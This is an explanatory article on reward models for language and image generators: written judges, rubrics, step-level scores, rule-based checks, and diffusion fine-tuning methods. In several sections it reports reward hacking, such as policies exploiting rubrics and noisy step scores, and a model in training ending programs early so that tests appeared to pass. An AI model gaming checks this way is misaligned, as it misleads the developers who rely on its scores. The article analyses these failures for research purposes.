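Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built one at DeepSeek called DeepSeek-GRM. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The developers trained it in two stages:

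1. *Fine-tuning on selected judgements.* A language model writes several judgements of each set of answers. The team discards those that disagree with the label in the dataset, as well as sets that every judgement got right, because these are too easy. For difficult sets, it also shows the model which answer is best and asks for a judgement. These hinted judgements sometimes skip the reasoning and go straight to the verdict.

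2. *Reinforcement learning.* The reward model acts as the policy, and its judgements are the outputs. A judgement earns +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 if it doesn't.

The reward in the second stage depends only on the verdict. A correct verdict reached for a bad reason still earns +1, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model judged the answer well. People or another model must still label the better answer in the training data.

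Because the model writes a different judgement each time, developers can sample several and add up the scores. If three judgements give answer A scores of 7, 6 and 8 and answer B scores of 7, 8 and 8, B wins by 23 to 21, although the first judgement was a tie. A scalar reward model would give the same scores every time. The team also trained a small "meta" reward model to recognise poor judgements, and counted only the half of the judgements that it rated highest.

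DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 on a group of benchmarks with one sampled judgement, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. When the meta reward model filtered the judgements, the averages rose to 72.0 with eight and 72.8 with 32. The gains are smaller when compared with a single judgement made by always choosing the most probable next token instead of sampling. That judgement scored 69.9, so using 32 sampled judgements added 1.1 points, or 2.9 with filtering.

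The next table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a Bradley–Terry reward model that the team built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. RMB is another general benchmark.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | One written judgement | 32 judgements, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Preference votes | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

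Reasoning in words doesn't always make a reward model more accurate. Written judgements did better on the two general benchmarks, but the Bradley–Terry model predicted votes better and was more often right about checkable answers.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that uses a different procedure and did much better at checking answers. The model first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and applies them to both answers. Some versions started as ordinary chat models, which the team fine-tuned on about 8,700 judgements by stronger models and then trained using GRPO with the same rewards of +1 and −1. Others started as existing reasoning models and skipped the fine-tuning. On one reasoning-heavy benchmark,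 a 32-billion-parameter version built from a reasoning model got 91.8% of the mathematics comparisons and 74.1% of the code comparisons right, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%.

RM-R1's scores also varied with its size. Averaged over three benchmarks, its two 32-billion-parameter versions scored 81.5 and 81.2, ahead of the best 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 78.8. But its two 7-billion-parameter versions scored 73.9 and 69.2, below an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork at 77.5. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues report that a generative reward model's accuracy is closely related to how well its base model reasons, especially in mathematics and code.

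J1, a judge that Meta developed in 2025, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. To discourage position bias, its developers included a reward that J1 earned only if it gave the correct verdict for both orders of the two responses.

Written judgements take a lot of computation to produce. If a prompt and answer contain 1,000 tokens and each judgement adds 500, a scalar reward model processes 1,000 tokens, while 32 judgements by a model of the same size involve about 48,000. That is more practical for a few important choices than for every output in a long training run.

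### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, often with weights. Suppose a user asks for a polite email of under 150 words requesting the return of a £900 deposit within 14 days. A judge scores two answers on each criterion from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests £900 within 14 days | 40% | 1 | 0.5 (no deadline) |
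| Adds no invented facts | 30% | 0 (claims a cleaner came) | 1 |
| Has a polite tone | 20% | 1 | 0.5 (rather curt) |
| Is under 150 words | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Answer A's score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.70, which ties with B even though A contains a false claim that could embarrass the user. If the first two criteria swapped weights, B would win by 0.75 to 0.60. A person or a model still has to choose the weights, but the rubric makes them visible, whereas a scalar reward model learns them implicitly from comparisons.

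People can write the criteria for a whole type of task, or a language model can derive them from each prompt. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek found that the quality of the criteria matters a great deal. A Gemma model judged 59.1% of a set of difficult chat comparisons correctly without written criteria, 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself and 68.0% with criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o didn't benefit from its own criteria, but improved slightly with selected ones. Developers can select criteria this way only if they already know the correct verdicts, so the results with selected criteria show what good criteria can achieve rather than how well a model would do on a new prompt.

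*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied rubrics to Chinese legal answers with the help of legal experts. It divided quality into style, legal content and reasoning. A program scores style by comparing features such as sentence length and legal vocabulary with those of real court documents. An AI judge scores content by checking the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A program checks the reasoning steps if the task prescribes them, and otherwise an AI judge checks them.

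The rubrics often gave the same score to answers of different quality. To separate such answers, the team trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs in which one answer had a clearly higher rubric score. The style model picked the better answer in 81.75% of test pairs, compared with 79% for the rubric.

For legal content, the researchers used each method to choose among answers from five language models and scored the choices on five legal tasks. Without selection, the five models' answers averaged 49.6. The answers chosen by the rubric averaged 60.3 and those chosen by the trained reward model averaged 66.3, but a general-purpose Skywork reward model reached 68.0 without any legal rubric. The specialised rubric produced useful training data, but the resulting selector was no better than a strong general reward model. Reinforcement learning with the legal reward models improved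 a policy on each of the three qualities.

A policy can exploit a rubric by satisfying its criteria without writing a better answer. In the deposit example, an email could score 1 on every criterion and still be addressed to the wrong person. In the legal example, the style score measures how closely an answer resembles court documents, so an answer that cites the wrong law could still score high. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes research in which policies exploited incomplete rubrics and the judge's mistakes, so that rubric scores rose more than quality did.

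### A score for each step

The reward models described so far judge a complete output, which can hide errors in a long solution. Suppose a problem asks for 15% of 80, plus 8. The correct answer is 20. A solution might wrongly give 15% of 80 as 10, then wrongly add 10 and 8 to get 20. A check of the final answer would accept this solution, although both steps are wrong.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. Developers can train it as a classifier that predicts the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, they can multiply these probabilities. If three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the solution scores 0.26, and the third step is the most likely to be wrong. An outcome reward model scores only the complete solution.

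*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made the approach widely known. People labelled the steps of a language model's solutions to competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, and the team released about 800,000 of these labels as PRM800K. The team trained a process reward model from GPT-4's base model and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. Its choices were correct for about 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. The two models had different training data, so step labels may not explain the whole difference.

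Human step labels are expensive because a labeller has to follow every line of a technical argument. Developers now often estimate them automatically. They stop a solution after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and count how many attempts reach the known answer. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed after step one, 7 after step two and 1 after step three, step three probably contains a mistake. For a solution with ten steps of equal length, making ten attempts from each step generates about 45 times as much text as the solution contains.

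OmegaPRM, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, uses a binary search to find the first error in a solution with fewer tests. It tests the middle of the solution first. If attempts to finish the solution from there still succeed, the first error probably comes later; otherwise it probably came earlier. Finding the first error among 16 steps takes about 4 tests instead of 16.

PRM800K's human labellers judged whether a step was correct, while the success rate used for these automatic labels measures whether the step is likely to lead to the right answer. The two can differ because a correct step can lead towards a dead end, and a language model can recover from a wrong one. Some developers therefore keep an automatic label only when an AI judge agrees with it. Others avoid step labels by training on whole solutions and calculating each step's share of the implied reward, using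 DPO's method of turning probabilities into a score.

Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often work better than outcome reward models for choosing or searching among solutions, when the step scores are reliable. The evidence for process reward models is weaker in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better and policies can exploit noisy step scores. For example, if each correct-looking step earned 0.9, a policy could raise its total from 4.5 to 18 by replacing a five-step solution with 20 trivial steps.

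DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. It reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and that a learned judge of steps leads to reward hacking. Developers still use step scores for AI agents, whose tasks can involve many actions before any final result. But *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) criticises bare step scores for being easy to exploit and for not explaining to an agent how to correct a mistake. Some newer process reward models write a critique of each step, and one also runs code to check the step, but this makes them slower.

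### Checking answers by rule

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a verifier extracts the final answer from the output and compares it with the correct one. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests. The reward can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no human comparisons or learned score.

Automatic checks avoid the over-optimisation that comes from a reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs. For example, a checker that correctly recognises the number 20 will do so however unusual the reasoning before it. According to its report on R1, DeepSeek also chose rules because retraining a neural reward model as the policy changed would have required more computing and complicated training.

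Training with verifiers has produced large improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues compare several models before and after reinforcement learning. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, rose from 32.2% to 65.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 22.7% to 46.4% on a programming benchmark. Both versions came from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is fairly clean. Researchers still disagree about whether such training gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it use abilities from pretraining more reliably.

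A reward of 0 or 1 provides little information about a long attempt. If two of eight solutions in a GRPO group are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if one solution failed only in its last line. Automatic checks also need a known answer or a good set of tests, so they don't work for most writing and advice. They can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

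A policy can exploit rules too, as in Wen's programming experiment. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to end programs early so that the tests appeared to pass. Developers can close such loopholes by adding tests and better protecting the test system, but only once they have thought of the loopholes. Checking only the final answer can also reward bad reasoning, as in the solution with two errors that cancelled out.

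DeepSeek used rules for some of R1's training, but for general requests it used reward models to score how helpful and harmless the answers were. It scored helpfulness on the final answer alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it, and harmlessness on the whole output, including the reasoning.

### How developers divide the work

The 2026 training reports describe a similar division. Developers use rules when a program can check the result, and learned judges for conversation, writing and other open-ended requests. Process reward models have no comparable role in these recipes.

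NVIDIA and DeepSeek now use people's judgements to help train judge models that reason in words, instead of using them to train scalar reward models. Even a developer who relies entirely on AI judges needs people to decide which qualities the judges should reward and to check that their verdicts are acceptable.

One request may need several kinds of score. If a user asks for a program and an explanation of how it works, tests can score the program but can't measure whether a beginner would understand the explanation. Developers can also use checks that need little compute to limit how often they run more demanding ones, as Liu and colleagues recommend for systems that have to score many outputs quickly. If 600 of 1,000 programs fail their tests, developers need to run a generative reward model on only the explanations for the other 400.

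## Reward models for image and video generators

Developers of image generators also use reward models, because nobody can write a formula for whether a picture is attractive and matches its prompt. They collect comparisons and fit scores to them much as developers of language models do. But most image generators don't build their output token by token, which changes how developers can use the scores to refine them.

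### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over a series of steps, often 40 or 50. During pretraining, developers add noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. At each generation step, the model uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the current image, then removes part of it. Many newer generators use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards the image.

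A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, so a tiny change in its weights either leaves a chosen token the same or replaces it with a different one. An image can change gradually, so training can calculate how fast the reward model's score changes as each of the generator's weights changes. Suppose raising one weight makes the sky bluer by 2 units for each unit of weight, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of blue. The score then rises by 6 for each unit of weight. Training can calculate these rates for every weight at once. Together they are called the gradient, and they show how to change the generator to get a higher score, whereas the score alone only shows how good one image was.

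Diffusion models are also hard to train with PPO, GRPO or DPO, because these methods all use the probability of an output, and calculating the probability of a finished image is impractical with a diffusion model.

### From comparisons to an image score

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first general reward models for images. Trained annotators rated pictures for realism, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt, then ranked the four to nine pictures made for each prompt. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs. The team used these pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss to train the model, starting from BLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. The model overfitted quickly, so they froze 70% of its layers.

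ImageReward agreed with annotators on 65.1% of held-out image pairs. On a separate set of pairs, annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 71.2%. Training on eight times as many prompts raised ImageReward's accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

In the same year, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices for *Pick-a-Pic* from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of a free web app typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The researchers trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices, starting from CLIP, another network pretrained on images and text. PickScore turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and measures how well the lists match.

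PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for friends and colleagues whom the researchers asked to guess. Random guessing scored 56.8%, rather than 50%, because the measure gave half a point for some ties. The researchers called PickScore's result "superhuman", but the test had only 500 examples, so the difference could be due to chance. The friends and colleagues also didn't know what the users had in mind.

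*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used a larger dataset and a larger network. The dataset, HPDv3, contains 1.17 million comparisons of 1.08 million images, including 57,759 high-quality photographs. Some of the choices came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The rest came from annotators who had passed a test, and 9 to 19 of them judged each pair. The team trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%, which excludes many pairs on which people disagree.

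HPSv3 starts from a Qwen vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It predicts an average score and a spread for each image, so that uncertain comparisons have less influence. The table shows how often four reward models matched human choices on four test sets.

| Reward model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
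| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

ImageReward beat PickScore on ImageReward's test set but lost by 9 points on Pick-a-Pic's, so a reward model may partly learn the standards of one group of raters. HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 depended heavily on the network it started from. A CLIP model trained on HPDv3's comparisons got only 63.5% right, less than PickScore. Predicting the spread of a score as well as its average added just 0.6 points.

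All four models give an image the same score for every user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 people who made the most choices.

### Passing the gradient back

Best-of-n sampling works unchanged for images. When Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per prompt and selected one with PickScore, people preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But a developer who wants good images on the first attempt has to train the generator.

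The ImageReward team's method, ReFL, trains the generator by passing the reward model's gradient back through a single denoising step. The generator removes noise as usual until a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, then jumps directly to an estimate of the finished image. ImageReward scores the estimate, and training adjusts the generator's weights using the gradient through that jump. The researchers chose late steps because estimates from the first 15 all scored badly, while from step 30 onwards they could use the scores to tell which images would turn out well. People preferred the trained model's images 58.8% of the time over those from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

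*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which completes all 50 steps before scoring the image. DRaFT can send the gradient back through every step, but this uses a lot of memory and the gradient can become enormous. Sending it back through only the last step gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. The same network performs every step, so what it learns from the last one also affects the others. The team improved the method further by repeatedly adding fresh noise to the finished image and averaging the resulting gradients.

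DRaFT raised the score from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. However, Xu and colleagues had found that using only the last step made training unstable and produced bad results. Clark's team trained a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, instead of the whole network, which may have helped avoid these problems.

Memory is still a constraint. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes using every step as prohibitive for large models, and notes that shortening the path saves memory but makes the gradient less accurate. These methods also need a reward that changes smoothly with the image. A program that counts giraffes doesn't provide one, although researchers can sometimes train a smooth substitute.

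### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a separate decision, much as a language model chooses one token at a time. Their method, DDPO, relies on the small amount of randomness in each step. The next picture, *x*, follows a normal distribution whose centre, μ, comes from the network, so its probability is easy to calculate:

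log-probability of a step = −‖*x* − μ‖² / 2σ² + a constant

Here ‖*x* − μ‖² is the squared distance between the picture and the centre, and σ is the size of the randomness. The reward model scores only the finished image. Training makes each step more probable in proportion to that score, by moving the predicted centres towards the pictures that led to high-scoring images. It limits each update as PPO does.

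DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 after 50,000 images were scored. Clark and colleagues reported this figure after the DDPO team told them that the original results came from faulty code. Black and colleagues also rewarded images when a vision-language model's description of them matched the prompt. Before training, the generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but learning from easier prompts at the same time helped it improve.

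Flow-matching models need an extra change, because the same starting noise always leads to the same image and later steps have no randomness to learn from. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. GRPO then works on groups of images as it does on groups of text outputs. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every denoising step gets the same advantage. GRPO treats the tokens in a text output the same way.

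Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. The reward came from an object detector and fixed rules. For example, an image with three giraffes instead of four gets a counting reward of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Training on prompts with two to four objects also raised accuracy on prompts with five or six, from 13% to 48%. Generating the training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

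DDPO's way of treating denoising is still in use. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with GRPO for generators that use only a few steps.

### DPO for diffusion models

DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, but its loss requires the probability of each output. Diffusion-DPO avoids this by applying the loss to the whole denoising path, as the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. In practice, training adds noise to the chosen and rejected images and measures how accurately the generator and a frozen reference model predict that noise. The implied reward becomes:

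implied reward = a constant × (reference model's error − generator's error)

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images, while the generator's is 0.095 on the chosen image and 0.103 on the rejected one. The implied rewards then differ by 0.008 times the constant, so a constant of 125 gives a difference of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Training lowers the loss by making the generator better at removing noise from images like the chosen one than from images like the rejected one.

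*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion XL's average ImageReward score on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.51 to 0.76, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning. The aesthetic predictor's score stayed at 5.99. These scores all come from reward models, so they are only indirect evidence that people would prefer the new images.

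### Images that score well but look wrong

Over-optimisation is often easy to see in images. Black's team used an aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings in which most of the top-rated images were artworks, so DDPO turned a generator of realistic animal pictures into one that made artistic drawings. When the reward was based on how well a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic, perhaps because the model could recognise cartoons more easily. Clark's team found that training on HPSv2 produced more colourful but less photographic images.

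The images can also become nearly identical. A reward model scores each image separately, so it doesn't penalize repetition. Four copies of an image that scores 0.9 have a higher average score than four different images that score 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9. With DRaFT, images first improved and then became very similar, with high scores.

Xu and colleagues used human judges to measure over-optimisation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion repeatedly on its own images, selected with ImageReward, using a method called RAFT. The judges preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original model's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

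Liu's team checked for this problem by using several models that had not provided the reward to score images generated from a separate set of prompts. The next table shows the effect of a KL penalty, with image quality scored by the DeQA model. The original generator scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | Image quality | ImageReward |
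|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and positions | No | 63% to 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects and positions | Yes | 63% to 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text in images | No | 59% to 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text in images | Yes | 59% to 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 to 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 to 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the two rule-based rewards, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced accuracy, although training took longer. With PickScore, quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noise led to almost the same picture. This didn't show up in the quality scores because they are also calculated one image at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore also overlaps with the models they used to check quality, so those checks may miss some of its errors.

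The team concluded that the penalty does more than stopping training early, whereas Gao and colleagues had found the two equivalent for text. The tasks may explain the difference, because Gao's proxy scored the whole answer, while a rule that counts giraffes ignores the rest of the picture. The penalty can therefore keep the rest close to the original without reducing the reward.

Developers have other ways to limit the damage. ReFL mixes in ordinary training on real images. With DRaFT, developers can scale down the added LoRA weights after training to get a generator partway between the original and the fully trained one.

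A better reward model also helps. Ma and colleagues repeatedly used a reward model to select the best image, added noise to it and generated new versions. When they used PickScore, the images became oversaturated and sometimes inconsistent with the prompt. With HPSv3 the images were more faithful, and people preferred them to the ones selected with ImageReward 87% of the time. However, Ma and colleagues developed HPSv3 themselves, and their test covered only 100 prompts.

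### Video

A video can be wrong even if every frame is attractive, for example if a falling glass passes through a table. Developers therefore need to judge motion and physical plausibility as well as appearance. Liu and colleagues suggest that object detectors and trackers could provide simple rewards for realistic, consistent movement, but expect video to need more advanced reward models. They also say developers have to balance realism, smoothness and coherence.

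These goals can conflict, because the easiest way to make a video smooth is to have hardly anything move. Suppose a reward combines three scores for a prompt about a running dog:

| Clip | Appearance | Smoothness | Shows the dog running | Equal weights | Half the weight on running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stands almost still | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Dog runs, with some flaws | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

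With equal weights, training would favour the dog that stands still, but a developer with separate scores can correct this by changing the weights.

The methods for training image generators carry over to video, since many video generators also use flow matching. Several members of the Flow-GRPO team had already adapted DPO to video. But reinforcement learning takes far more computation for video because each sample takes more to generate. *OP-GRPO* (2026), which works with groups of images or videos, reduces the need for new samples by training on outputs from earlier versions of the generator and correcting for how likely the current version is to produce them.
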